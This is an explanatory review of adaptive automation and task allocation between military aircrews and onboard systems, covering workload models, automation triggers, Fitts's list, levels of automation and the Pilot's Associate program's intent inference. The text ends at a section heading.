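# Adaptive automation and dynamic task allocation between aircrews and onboard intelligent systems

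## Crew tasks, workload and three kinds of automation

Adaptive automation changes its own share of the work during operation, in response to the situation or the user's state. In a military cockpit, the work is everything a crew must do to fly the aircraft and carry out the mission. Engineers call the division of this work between crew and machines task allocation, or function allocation. Designers have usually settled it before the aircraft flew. In the mid-1970s, pilots were introduced to the idea of changing the allocation during flight. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, quotes the engineer William Rouse as saying that the pilots' comments "ranged from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987, Rouse found pilots' comments positive, though still conservative.

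Adaptive automation is meant to address the drawbacks of a fixed division of tasks. A pilot may need help with a task at one moment and not the next, and someone who only watches a machine work can lose track of what it is doing and become less skilled at doing the job by hand. Parasuraman and colleagues described an alternative in which the pilot controls a process by hand while demand is moderate and passes it to the automation when demand peaks. They added that nobody had yet demonstrated the benefit reliably in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit. Researchers have disputed ever since whether a changing division is better than a fixed one, and whether the pilot or the machine should make the change.

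### What a combat crew does

Pilots have traditionally had four jobs: controlling the aircraft, navigating, communicating by radio and managing the aircraft's systems. A combat crew also searches with radar and cameras, defends itself against missiles, and aims and releases weapons. *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026) describes modern fighter pilots as increasingly "mission managers", who must combine sensor data, radio traffic and tactical information under time pressure.

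These jobs arrive at an uneven rate. *Biocybernetics and Pilot Performance* (1979), by the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, divides a fighter pilot's mission into thirteen stages, including launch, interception, missile avoidance, ground strike, in-flight refuelling and landing, each with its own timeline of tasks. *Operator Workload Predictions for the Revised AH-64A Workload Prediction Model* (Hamilton and Bierbaum, 1992) quantifies the demands on the crew of the AH-64A Apache, the US Army's two-seat attack helicopter. The pilot flies while the copilot/gunner navigates and engages targets.

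Analysts divided an attack mission into 7 phases, 52 distinct segments and 698 tasks. They rated how heavily each task drew on five kinds of attention, using scales that ran up to 7: visual, auditory, kinesthetic (the feel of the controls), cognitive and psychomotor. For every half-second of the mission, a computer model added up the ratings of all the tasks a crew member was doing at once. A pilot who holds the aircraft's attitude (1.0), checks the scene outside (1.0) and talks on the radio (5.3) carries a cognitive load of 7.3. The model counts a total of 8 or more on any one scale as an overload. An equation fitted to the ratings of Black Hawk helicopter pilots in a simulator converted the averages on the five scales into a single score from 0 to 100.

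| Part of the mission | Pilot | Copilot/gunner |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating in the holding area, inbound | 47.9 | 58.8 |
| Flying very low towards the battle | 62.9 | 49.3 |
| Setting up the battle position | 74.9 | 51.6 |
| Pilot fires the gun with the helmet sight | 72.5 | 33.0 |
| Rearming and refuelling | 36.6 | 23.7 |

The pilot's predicted workload thus doubles between the refuelling point and the battle position. The pilot's and gunner's workloads peak at different times, and Hamilton and Bierbaum found no significant correlation between the two sets of scores across all 52 segments. They concluded that the crew could even out the load without new automation by moving tasks from the pilot to the gunner in particular segments. However, the scores are model estimates for a proficient crew in good weather, with no casualties or emergencies, and neither crew member reached overload under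 those conditions. The rise and fall in workload over the mission is probably a better guide than the absolute level.

### Workload, awareness and taking over

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to that person's capacity, so the same task can create different workloads for two pilots. Performance declines when demand exceeds capacity, but a pilot with too little to do may also disengage, make errors and react slowly.

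Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Out-of-the-loop performance loss means that people are slower or perform worse when they take over a task that automation had been doing. McDaniel, quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, estimated in 1988 that a fighter pilot who watches the automation continuously can step in about one second after it fails. A pilot busy with something else needs several seconds, because he must first work out what has failed and what to do about it, and in many situations the aircraft would not survive that delay. McDaniel concluded that pilots dare not look away from a critical task that imperfectly reliable automation is doing for them. Such automation therefore frees very little of their attention.

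### One threat report, three kinds of automation

When sensors on a jet detect an incoming missile, the crew or an onboard system must assess the report, choose a response and release decoys. The ALE-47, a decoy dispenser in service, uses data from radar and missile warning sensors and can run in manual, semi-automatic or automatic mode, according to BAE Systems' product page, *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System*. *ALE 47*, a briefing on the same equipment, describes how each mode divides the work. In manual mode, the crew decides whether to respond and picks a preprogrammed response. In semi-automatic mode, the dispenser analyses the threat and selects the type, number, pattern and timing of the decoys, and the crew consents to the release. In fully automatic mode, the dispenser does all of this and releases the decoys without crew consent. Each mode is a level of automation,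 a step on a scale from full human control to full machine control.

In static automation, the designer fixes the machine's share of the work, though the pilot may switch the automation on or off. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), gives the ordinary autopilot as its example. A dispenser that had only the semi-automatic mode would also be static, because every threat report would go through the same machine analysis and need the same human consent, whether the pilot was cruising or halfway through an attack.

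With adaptable automation, the pilot changes the machine's share of the work during flight. For example, a crew may fly towards the target with the dispenser in semi-automatic mode, then select fully automatic just before entering defended airspace. The crew keeps control of how the work is divided, but choosing the mode is itself a task, and Vogl and colleagues point out that it can intrude on pilots who already have too much to do.

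Adaptive automation makes that change itself. An adaptive dispenser would leave the release decision with the pilot in normal conditions and take it over when the pilot was overloaded or the missile was too close for a human to respond in time. Afterwards it would give the decision back. Each transfer of a task between human and machine is a handoff. A handoff is voluntary if the pilot starts or confirms it, and forced if the machine imposes it.

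Automation is adaptive only if the division of tasks between crew and system changes during the flight. A dispenser left in fully automatic mode from takeoff to landing would respond to every missile, but it would not be adaptive, because the release decision would never pass between the system and the crew. Much of the literature on adaptive automation concerns systems that nobody has built. Vogl and colleagues searched about ten years of aviation research, up to 2023, and retrieved 133 relevant articles in full. Only 13 applied adaptive automation. Most of the others were reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers.

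### What sets off the change

An adaptive system needs a trigger: an event, measurement or model output that causes it to reallocate a task. Parasuraman and colleagues sorted triggers into critical-event logic, measurement of the pilot's workload, physiological assessment and models of pilot performance. They regarded the pilot's performance as one gauge of workload among several. Prinzel's 2003 NASA report, *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, lists performance separately, which is convenient because many experiments use it alone as the trigger.

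Critical events are the simplest trigger. Planners write rules before the flight, and each rule takes effect when a specified event occurs during the mission. In the Navy report's example, the automation takes over all of the aircraft's defensive measures at the start of a "pop-up" weapon delivery, in which the aircraft approaches low and then climbs to attack. Such rules can follow military doctrine closely and don't require measuring or modelling the pilot, but this means they don't respond to the pilot's actual condition. The pop-up rule rests on the assumption that every pilot is overloaded at that point, and it doesn't help one who is struggling at another. Rules can also interact in ways that planners did not foresee. The designers of Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, kept its rule base small so that planners could understand the consequences of the rules.

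A system can instead monitor the pilot's performance. For example, the autopilot could take over altitude-keeping if the aircraft strays too far from its assigned altitude. Prinzel cites the psychologist Mark Scerbo's objection that this would be "entirely reactive", because the help arrives after the error. Performance can also hold steady while a pilot runs short of capacity. Hamann and colleagues had 14 airline pilots correct the altitude of a simulated Airbus while setting headings from memory, at four levels of difficulty. The pilots reported a higher workload with each increase in difficulty. Their accuracy on the headings dropped significantly only at the hardest level, and difficulty had no significant effect on their reaction times to altitude deviations. A trigger that relied on those two measures would have failed to detect two of the three increases in workload.

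Physiological signals could fill some of that gap, because sensors can record them continuously, even when the pilot touches nothing. For instance, a cockpit system might take over routine radio calls when heart rate and brain activity together indicated high workload. In the same simulator study, the pilots' heart rate was about eight beats per minute higher at the hardest level than at the easiest. But heart rate did not distinguish between the two easiest levels or between the two hardest, and the eye-movement measures did not distinguish between any of the levels. The pilots also did not experience the physical strain of flying a high-performance aircraft, and Hamann and colleagues want to see whether the heart-rate finding holds under that strain.

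Even an accurate measure of workload may not reveal that a pilot is in trouble. *Fighter Pilot’s performance and mental workload* compared a weapons instructor's ratings of fighter pilots' performance with their workload, measured by heart-rate variability. Poor performance went with high workload during instrument approaches but with low workload in the combat phases. The pilots who performed poorly in combat with low workload had little awareness of what the mission required, and automation triggered by high workload would not have assisted them.

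Models of the operator or the task replace measurement with calculation. One kind estimates demand. For example, a computer could run sums like those of Hamilton and Bierbaum in flight and take over a task whenever the total for vision was about to reach 8. Another kind performs intent inference, working out the pilot's goal from the pilot's actions and the mission plan. If the pilot turned hard and dived after a missile warning, the system might infer an evasive manoeuvre and prepare countermeasures. Both kinds can miss whatever their underlying theory leaves out, such as bad weather in the Apache model or an individual pilot's unusual skill. This problem is worse in war. Parasuraman and colleagues report the argument that an enemy will do everything possible to make the situation unpredictable, and that human reasoning may then serve better than a system of deductive rules.

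Designers can combine these families. For example, a critical event could arm the system, and a measurement could then determine whether it acts. Any trigger based on workload must identify which kind of load is too high. A pilot with too much to look at may still be able to listen easily, so a general overload signal could lead the machine to take over the wrong task.

### Four questions for every case

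Engineers have built adaptive systems for different aircraft and missions, and in different decades. These systems can be compared using four questions similar to those that Parasuraman and colleagues put to designers in 1992, such as who does the adapting, when and how.

- **Which tasks moved?** Sometimes none did. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) point out that a system can also adapt by showing a stressed user less detail, or by giving information in sound instead of on a screen. The crew then keeps the same tasks in an easier form.
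- **What triggered the move?** The answer may be one of the four families, a combination of them, or simply the pilot's hand on a switch.
- **Who had authority over it?** The Navy report recommended that designers make every effort to require the pilot's consent, with rare exceptions for immediate threats to life. Charles Billings and David Woods, whom Prinzel quotes, went further in 1994 and called adaptive automation, as it then stood, "a potentially serious threat" to the authority a pilot needs in order to answer for the safety of the flight.
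- **What did the researchers measure, and against what?** Pilots may rate their workload lower without flying a better mission. And a comparison with fully manual flight cannot show whether adaptive automation does better than a good static system.

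## Fitts's 1951 list and the levels of automation

The best-known attempt to say which tasks suit people and which suit machines comes from air traffic control. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board was planning new equipment and funded a study of the part human operators should play in it. Ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, visited control centres and laboratories that summer. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), laid out a long-range research programme with the goals of safety and efficiency. The list comparing people and machines takes up part of one of the report's 84 pages and sums up a chapter that the group presented as a mixture of experimental evidence and informed opinion.

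| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
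| Inductive reasoning, from many observations to a new principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Measurements supported some entries on the list. The human eye can see the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. In one flight experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see either the instruments or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they used the instruments and 1.35 seconds when they looked outside. The entry on judgement had no measurements. The group wrote only about "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later.

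### Machines that monitor people

Fitts and his co-authors described four kinds of control system:

- **Fully automatic control.** People only produce and maintain the equipment.
- **Automatic control with human monitoring.** People watch for trouble and take over in an emergency.
- **Semi-automatic control.** Machinery does most of the work, and people perform certain critical functions that call for judgement and planning.
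- **Primary control by people.** Operators make most of the decisions, with the help of better displays, computers and communications.

Fitts and his colleagues did not choose between the alternatives, but they had serious doubts about human monitoring. Norman Mackworth's studies of 1949 and 1950 suggested that people become bored and inattentive when they have little to do for long periods. A bored monitor may also lack the understanding of current and very recent traffic that an operator needs to take over in an emergency.

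Fitts therefore proposed that machines should monitor people, rather than the reverse. Equipment would prevent a controller or pilot from breaking a basic safety rule, for example by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way. Men kept the trains moving, while automatic equipment was mainly responsible for preventing collisions. Automatic ground collision avoidance later brought a similar arrangement to fighters. The group knew that its 1951 proposal went further than the evidence. Its research programme asked for studies of power plants and military lookout posts to test whether people really are poor monitors.

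### Two rules for dividing the work

Later engineers derived the compensatory principle from the list, which assigns each task to whichever performs it better, people or machines. The principle rests on four premises.

1. A designer can break the work into separate tasks and describe each one without saying who will do it.
2. A common measure, such as speed or error rate, applies to people and machines alike.
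3. The result of the comparison still holds in the conditions where the crew will use the system.
4. Giving one task to a machine leaves the other tasks, and the people who do them, as they were.

Under the rule, the machine releases decoys during a missile attack because it reacts in a fraction of a second and can time each release exactly. Under the same rule in 1951, the pilot would have judged whether a flash on the ground was a missile launch or a burning vehicle.

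Fitts and his co-authors considered more than whether a person or a machine does a task better. They thought that jobs should keep people active and interested, that the best-informed person should make each decision, and that nobody should have too much of the work. They also told planners to consider cost, training and the loss of skills. They noted that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may fly less well by hand.

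Under the leftover principle, engineers automate whatever they can and people do the rest, with no comparison of how well each would do a task. Alphonse Chapanis, one of the ten psychologists, thought it reasonable to "mechanize everything that can be mechanized". The two principles differ on any task that a machine can do but a person does better. If a computer could tell missile launches from fires, but less reliably than a pilot, the pilot would keep the task under the compensatory principle and the computer would take it over under the leftover principle.

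The leftover principle is easy to apply and probably describes much real engineering. Licklider observed in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that the operators of some large control systems mainly handled the functions that had proved infeasible to automate. Such jobs can be hard to do well, because nobody designed them as jobs. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. The operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions, the hardest part of the work, and gets little practice at the rest. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods accept full mechanisation only where designers can guarantee that the machine will always work and will never suddenly need a human.

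### Ten levels between manual and automatic

Both rules assign a whole task to either a person or a computer, but the two often work on a task together. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met this problem in remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators of these vehicles perform at different degrees of automation.

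A system in their laboratory shows the kind of cooperation they had in mind. The operator guided a mechanical arm to a nut and recorded a few positions. The computer then turned the nut, pulled on it and measured the resistance. Strong resistance meant that the nut was still on the bolt, so the computer repeated the cycle. Once the nut came free, the operator got control back. The operator could also take over at any time by pulling on the control stick.

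Their scale has ten levels. In its most familiar wording, which dates from 2000, the computer:

1. offers no help, so the human does everything;
2. offers a complete set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. recommends one;
5. carries out its recommendation if the human approves;
6. gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out;
7. acts, and always tells the human afterwards;
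8. acts, and tells the human only if asked;
9. acts, and tells the human only if it decides to;
10. decides and acts alone, ignoring the human.

For a pilot under attack, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because it changes what happens when the pilot is too busy to answer. At level 5 the aircraft releases no decoys, while at level 6 it releases them when the time to veto runs out. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the pilot learns afterwards, but a pilot who doesn't know that the dispenser has fired may count on decoys that are gone.

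### Four stages and one missile

A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which part of a task the machine is doing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a design has four settings. The settings for evading a missile could range as follows.

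| Stage | Low level of automation | High level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The pilot looks outside for a smoke trail | Sensors search all around the aircraft and filter out false signals |
| Analysing it | The pilot estimates where the missile is heading | A computer identifies the missile and calculates the time to impact |
| Deciding | The pilot chooses between decoys, a hard turn or both | The computer chooses the response |
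| Acting | The pilot releases each decoy and flies the turn | The computer releases the decoys and flies the turn |

The three modes of the ALE-47 decoy dispenser have different automation profiles. On an aircraft with missile warning sensors, acquisition is highly automated in all three. In manual mode, the crew does the analysis and makes the decision. Semi-automatic mode automates the analysis and puts the decision at level 5. Fully automatic mode differs from semi-automatic only in the decision, which is at level 7 or higher. The pilot flies the evasive turn by hand in every mode, so an aircraft that flew the turn automatically would have a different profile even with the same dispenser.

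The 2000 model includes a procedure for choosing the settings. The designer first considers how a proposed level would affect users' workload, situation awareness, skills and tendency to trust the machine too much, and then considers reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The settings may also change during operation, so the model is convenient for describing adaptive automation. For example, a trigger could raise the decision stage from level 5 to level 6 when a missile is close and leave the other stages unchanged. Britain's Cognitive Cockpit programme used a shorter scale of six levels of authority.

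The model describes designs better than it predicts how crews will perform with them. In an exchange with the engineer David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They wanted researchers to move from constrained laboratory tasks to the problems that designers face in real workplaces. The single scale also wrongly implies that more automation always means less human control. For example, a sensor that detects a missile five seconds earlier gives the pilot more choices.

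### Objections to the comparison

By the early 1960s, engineers still had no accepted method for allocating tasks, and Alan Swain and Joseph Wohl reported that ten years of research had brought the field no closer to one than Fitts had. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that comparing people with machines was the mistake. He reasoned that if a designer can describe a human task in the terms used for machines, an engineer can in principle build a machine to do it, making the human unnecessary, and if the designer cannot, there is no basis for comparison. Jordan did not dispute the facts in Fitts's list. In his view, people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible, so designers should ask how to combine them to complement each other.

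Fitts came to see the same paradox, and in 1962 he called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the list in 2014. They replied to Jordan that the list never described people purely as machines, because its human column contains abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that no one in 1951 could describe mechanically. Their reply holds for 1951 but becomes less convincing as engineers learn to build machines with those abilities.

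In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) disputed the premise that a task can be moved between human and machine without changing the rest of the work. The title comes from a nickname for lists like Fitts's, "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argued that automation transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so listing who does what misses the main effect. They preferred to ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

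The decoy dispenser illustrates their point. After it takes over the analysis, the pilot must remember which mode is on, judge whether the machine's reading of the threat is believable, and keep track of how many decoys remain. These tasks didn't exist when the pilot did the analysis, so comparing the old tasks would not have revealed them.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a more sweeping charge, that human engineering tried from the beginning to make people perform more reliably, like the machines beside them. The 1951 report does not fit this charge well. In its foreword, Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, endorsed the principle that "machines should be made for men". Another passage there warns against relying only on a machine model of human behaviour.

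De Winter and Dodou pointed out that the report had anticipated several later criticisms, including the loss of manual skill and the difficulty of taking over when a machine fails. But they mainly argued that the list is a good scientific theory. They judged it by six criteria, including plausibility, simplicity and agreement with the evidence, and concluded that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that engineers automate what machines do better. The list is also easy to understand and applies to almost any kind of work, which helps explain why it has survived. A 1997 review by Older and colleagues found that practitioners still used the list or its variants more than any other allocation technique.

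This defence explains the list's popularity better than it justifies the compensatory principle. Routine tasks have gone to machines and judgement has stayed with people, as one would expect from the list. But the leftover principle predicts nearly the same pattern, because routine tasks are also the easiest to automate. A theory of what engineers have done also isn't a guide to what they should do next. Dekker and Woods have the stronger argument about side effects, but a designer who accepts everything they wrote must still decide whether the crew or the computer releases the decoys. Gavan Lintern similarly complained that anyone who wants to work with engineers cannot abandon task allocation.

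### What machines have overtaken by 2026

Machines have surpassed people in two abilities that Fitts's list assigned to humans. By the late 1970s, television cameras could work in less light than the human eye needs. Computers now store far more information than any person and can search it in moments, although finding the one relevant fact in an unfamiliar emergency is harder than storing it.

Machines have most recently gained ground in inductive reasoning and improvisation. De Winter and Dodou already counted machine learning as a form of induction in 2014. On improvisation, Fitts and his co-authors wrote that a machine would attempt only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text, now write working programs for problems their designers never saw.

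It is less clear whether machines have surpassed people at perception. De Winter and Dodou noted that computers could beat people at recognising faces and reading lips, but only under certain circumstances. The strengths Fitts assigned to machines have also become less certain. He expected machines to do routine work uniformly and dependably, but a language model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Judgement has no agreed test, so nobody can say whether machines have surpassed people at it.

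These gains do not guarantee success in a cockpit, where a computer must answer in seconds while an enemy tries to deceive it. But they make a permanent ranking of people and machines harder to defend, and the number of tasks that either could do is growing. Rouse asked in 1994 why a task should belong to only one performer when a human or a computer could do it acceptably. Such a task can go to whichever has spare capacity at that moment.

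## The Pilot's Associate and inferring what a pilot intends

Software that shares tasks with a pilot has to estimate what the pilot is trying to do. A pilot who leaves the planned route may be avoiding a missile site, chasing a target or heading home short of fuel, and needs different help in each case. The Pilot's Associate was the first large program to tackle this problem. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force ran it from the mid-1980s until about 1991. They meant it for single-seat fighters, whose pilots have no second crew member to share the work.

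An associate system is a set of cooperating programs that tracks the mission and the crew's goals, and advises or acts much as a junior crew member would. As Miller and Dorneich explain in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (2006), the designers chose "associate" over terms such as "drone", "assistant" and "coach". An associate has some authority to start an action or interrupt the pilot, but it works towards the pilot's goals. In 1999 Miller wrote that an associate must cover roughly the same range of activities as a human expert, take the initiative when necessary while generally following the human's lead, and coordinate its help across everything going on. An autopilot that holds altitude perfectly would not qualify, because it does one job and waits for instructions.

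### Strategic Computing and two teams

DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Robert Kahn, who headed the agency's computing office, thought research was too uncertain to promise particular products. The director, Robert Cooper, thought Washington would not pay for a general "technology base". According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper won the argument by building the proposal around three military systems: a driverless scout vehicle for the Army, a battle-planning system for the Navy and an electronic crew member for the Air Force.

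The Air Force wanted a pilot's associate because its cockpits already held more information than a pilot could use. "He doesn't need any more sensors or switches," Brigadier General Ronald Yates, who managed the F-16 program, said of the fighter pilot in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane*. Yates wanted something that would point out the threat about to kill the pilot. *The Pilot's Associate* (Rouse and Hummel, 1987) described the program as both a test of DARPA's work on speech processing, knowledge-based systems and parallel computers and a way to improve pilots' situation awareness.

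Early studies concluded that five expert systems could do the job together. An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from specialists, often in the form "if this, then that". Two teams started building in 1986. Lockheed led eight companies and university groups on a system for air combat, and McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three companies on one for attacking ground targets. In a separate, smaller project, Boeing built four prototype expert systems and connected them to a flight simulator. Pohlmann and Payne (1988) describe this project in *Pilot's Associate Demonstration One*.

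Accounts of the cost differ. Good Science Project reports that DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed and $8.8 million to McDonnell, and that each company was willing to pay half of its development costs. If DARPA's money was the other half, the two efforts cost about $44 million. Miller and Dorneich put each award at about $40 million, or $80 million in total. The higher figure may include later phases. The companies had a commercial reason to contribute, since they expected the work to help them bid for the Advanced Tactical Fighter, the Air Force's next big aircraft contract.

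### Two assessors, two planners and an interface

*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) divides the system into five parts. Two were assessors, one tracking the world outside the aircraft and the other tracking the aircraft's own systems. A tactics planner responded to immediate threats, while a mission planner worked out how those threats affected the plan the pilot had been briefed on. The fifth part, the pilot-vehicle interface, connected the other four to the pilot.

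A stuck fuel valve, one of the problems in a Lockheed demonstration, illustrates how the parts of the Pilot's Associate could work together. The systems assessor would detect the fault and report how much fuel the engines could still use. The mission planner would check that amount against the planned route and propose a shorter one. If the new route passed close to a missile site, the tactics planner would have to prepare a defence. The interface would then show the pilot the fault and the proposed route, preferably without hiding a more urgent threat.

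Rouse and Hammer explain in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems* that the interface chose its displays in two ways. Each event, such as a compressor stall, had a small program, rarely longer than fifty lines, that checked the state of the aircraft, the pilot and the surroundings and then picked a display. The other displays depended on the pilot's active plans, which were the plans the software inferred the pilot was carrying out. Each plan had a list of the information needed to execute it, which for a normal landing could include a map of the airport and its radio frequencies. The knowledge base held more than 500 of these information requirements, each with five to ten parameters.

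A plan could become active when the pilot accepted a planner's proposal or when the interface inferred the plan from the pilot's actions. In Lockheed's early work, each expert system pursued its own objective, and the pilot sometimes got conflicting advice. The active plans helped keep the systems consistent by giving them a shared record of what the pilot was trying to do, which served as a common basis for choosing among their recommendations.

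The associate mostly took over finding and arranging information, but it could also take over other tasks. A function called adaptive aiding decided whether to help the pilot by giving a task to the automation. *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, by McCoy and Boys, describes how the McDonnell team prepared for such decisions by sorting tasks into five groups: those only a pilot could do, those a pilot did better, those either could do, those a computer did better and those only a computer could do. This is close to Fitts's comparison of people and machines, except that tasks in the middle groups could be reallocated during flight. McCoy and Boys expected the computer's groups to keep growing.

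The system used a model of the pilot's plans, together with the state of the mission and the pilot's workload, to determine when to help. In principle, the pilot kept authority. Miller and Dorneich write that associates could operate radios, sensors, flight controls and even weapons if the pilot permitted it, and that pilots usually gave permission for particular behaviours on the ground before the mission. Advance permission saves time in combat, but a pilot may have agreed to an action hours earlier, without knowing the circumstances in which the software would take it.

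### From an action to a plan

Intent inference means working out a pilot's goal from the pilot's actions. Human performance models, which designers already used to compare cockpits before building them, work in the opposite direction. They start from a situation, such as a missile launch, and predict the demands on the pilot, the plan the pilot will form and the actions that will follow. McCoy and Boys proposed putting such a model inside the aircraft and running it backwards, from the observed action to the procedure, the purpose and finally the situation the pilot seems to be responding to.

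Miller and Dorneich trace the reasoning in the Pilot's Associate to a 1985 paper by Norman Geddes on scripts and plans. In artificial intelligence at the time, a script was a stored sequence of the actions people normally take in a familiar situation. Scripts suit routine work such as takeoff, where one step predicts the next. The McDonnell team's "procedures" had a similar role and allowed for steps in a different order.

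Lockheed's team used a plan-goal graph for less predictable behaviour. Rouse, Geddes and Hammer (1990), in *Computer-aided fighter pilots*, call it the key to the system's architecture. Actions are at the bottom. Each action is connected upward to the plans it could be part of, and each plan to the goals it could serve, which may themselves belong to larger plans. The graph has three kinds of link. An interpretation link connects an action to a plan that can explain it, or a plan to a goal that can explain it. An exclusion link joins two plans that make no sense together, such as landing normally and landing with limited thrust. An information link joins a plan to the displays it requires.

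Taken together, the two teams' accounts describe a procedure like this:

1. The software detects an action through the stick, throttle, switches, touch screens or voice commands.
2. It checks whether the action fits a procedure or plan that is already active. A fit strengthens the existing estimate of what the pilot is doing.
3. If nothing fits, it follows the interpretation links upwards from the action. Each link has a rule with conditions, such as a maximum altitude, and the software drops any plan whose conditions fail.
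4. It continues from plan to goal to larger plan until it reaches something that is already active. The new plan then counts as an explanation, because it serves a purpose the pilot is known to have.
5. It activates the new plan, removes any plans that the new one excludes and changes the displays.
6. If no path leads to an active plan or goal, it treats the action as a possible error, and a separate error monitor judges how serious the error would be.

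McCoy and Boys list several possible reasons for an unexplained action, not all of them pilot mistakes. The software may be wrong about the pilot's goal, or the pilot may have started a second procedure alongside the first. The pilot may also have skipped a step, done something unsuitable or missed a change in the situation. Depending on the reason, the software could revise its estimate, carry out the missing step, warn the pilot or display the information that the pilot seems to lack. Carrying out a skipped step would be dangerous if the pilot had left it out on purpose.

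### Raising the landing gear

Rouse and Hammer illustrate the graph with the landing gear lever. It has only two positions, but four plans can explain why a pilot raises it.

| Plan | Why the pilot would raise the gear |
|---|---|
| Climb | The aircraft has just taken off |
| Go-around | The landing looks bad, so the pilot climbs away to try again |
| Gear cycle | The wheels did not lock, so the pilot retracts them for another attempt |
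| Gear-up landing | The wheels cannot be made safe, so the aircraft will slide along the runway on its skin |

Suppose a pilot is approaching the runway with "normal landing" as the active plan. The pilot lowers the gear, two wheels lock, the third shows no lock, and the pilot raises the gear again. Raising it is not a step in a normal landing, so the software searches upwards and finds the four plans. The aircraft has not just taken off, which rules out the climb. A gear-up landing makes sense only if at most one of the three wheels works after several attempts, but this was the first attempt and two wheels locked.

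That leaves the go-around and the gear cycle, and the lever movement alone is not enough to tell them apart. If the pilot also adds power and climbs, the go-around becomes the better explanation. Its exclusion link removes the normal landing from the active plans, and the displays for another circuit replace those for touchdown. If the aircraft stays on its approach, the pilot is probably cycling the gear and still intends to land. A wheels-up warning would then be useless because the pilot already knows and is dealing with the cause.

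### Why the software did not ask

Pilots most need help at the worst times to ask them what they intend, even if they could answer in a second or two. McCoy and Boys argued that demand for intent inference in fighters came mainly from limited time and high workload, and that a pilot has little time to teach a computer what he needs. Rouse and colleagues designed their system to make recommendations without quizzing pilots during air combat.

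Pilots could give the McDonnell system commands, and the software inferred only what they had not said. The system accepted simple commands as well as short phrases, such as "fence check", that each stood for a whole series of actions.

Later experience made researchers more cautious. Miller and Dorneich warn against relying too heavily on inferred intent, because pilots feel they have lost control of the system, and may actually have lost it. They report that operators often refused to use associate systems in realistic settings unless they could control or override them. They favour letting pilots tell the system their plans directly, as they would a human copilot. A short correction takes some attention, but less than undoing unwanted help.

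### Where the inference fails

Some actions are ambiguous until later events clarify them. Lowering the gear for a second time may be another step in the gear cycle or the start of a normal landing. Rouse and Hammer point out that the correct interpretation depends on whether the wheels lock, which takes a few seconds. The software must either wait for that result or infer the pilot's intent without it. A few seconds' delay matters little on a long approach, but it could use up most of the time available to respond to a missile.

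Other actions belong to plans that are missing from the library. The example graph had no entry for an arrested landing, in which a hook on the aircraft catches a cable across the runway. A pilot might also lower the gear early because the hydraulic system is starting to fail, or aim for a stretch of highway that the software does not recognise as a landing site. In each case the pilot is acting sensibly, but the graph has either no explanation or the wrong one.

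The way engineers built the library made such gaps likely. Experts wrote down their knowledge on paper forms, within a structure the engineers had already designed. The engineers then reworked the material considerably to make the programs run properly, and rarely asked the experts whether the changes made sense.

Deliberate improvisation is harder still. Pilots sometimes use equipment in ways its designers did not intend. Fighters may carry a bottle of compressed air to force the landing gear down after a hydraulic failure, and Rouse and Hammer note that on some designs it might also force the gear up for a belly landing. Pilots may also practise emergencies. A rule that identifies a limited-thrust landing by the presence of a damaged engine will miss a pilot practising one with a healthy engine. Rouse and Hammer considered that rule wrong because an intent model has to describe what the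 pilot is doing rather than what the pilot ought to be doing.

Combat manoeuvres are harder to interpret than the use of landing gear. The software can detect exactly when a lever moves, but a change in heading could be the start of a turn, a small correction or part of a longer manoeuvre. Good Science Project reports that the technology could not recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict the geometry that would result from them. This was a more serious weakness for a system meant for air combat than a missing type of landing.

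### What the demonstrations measured

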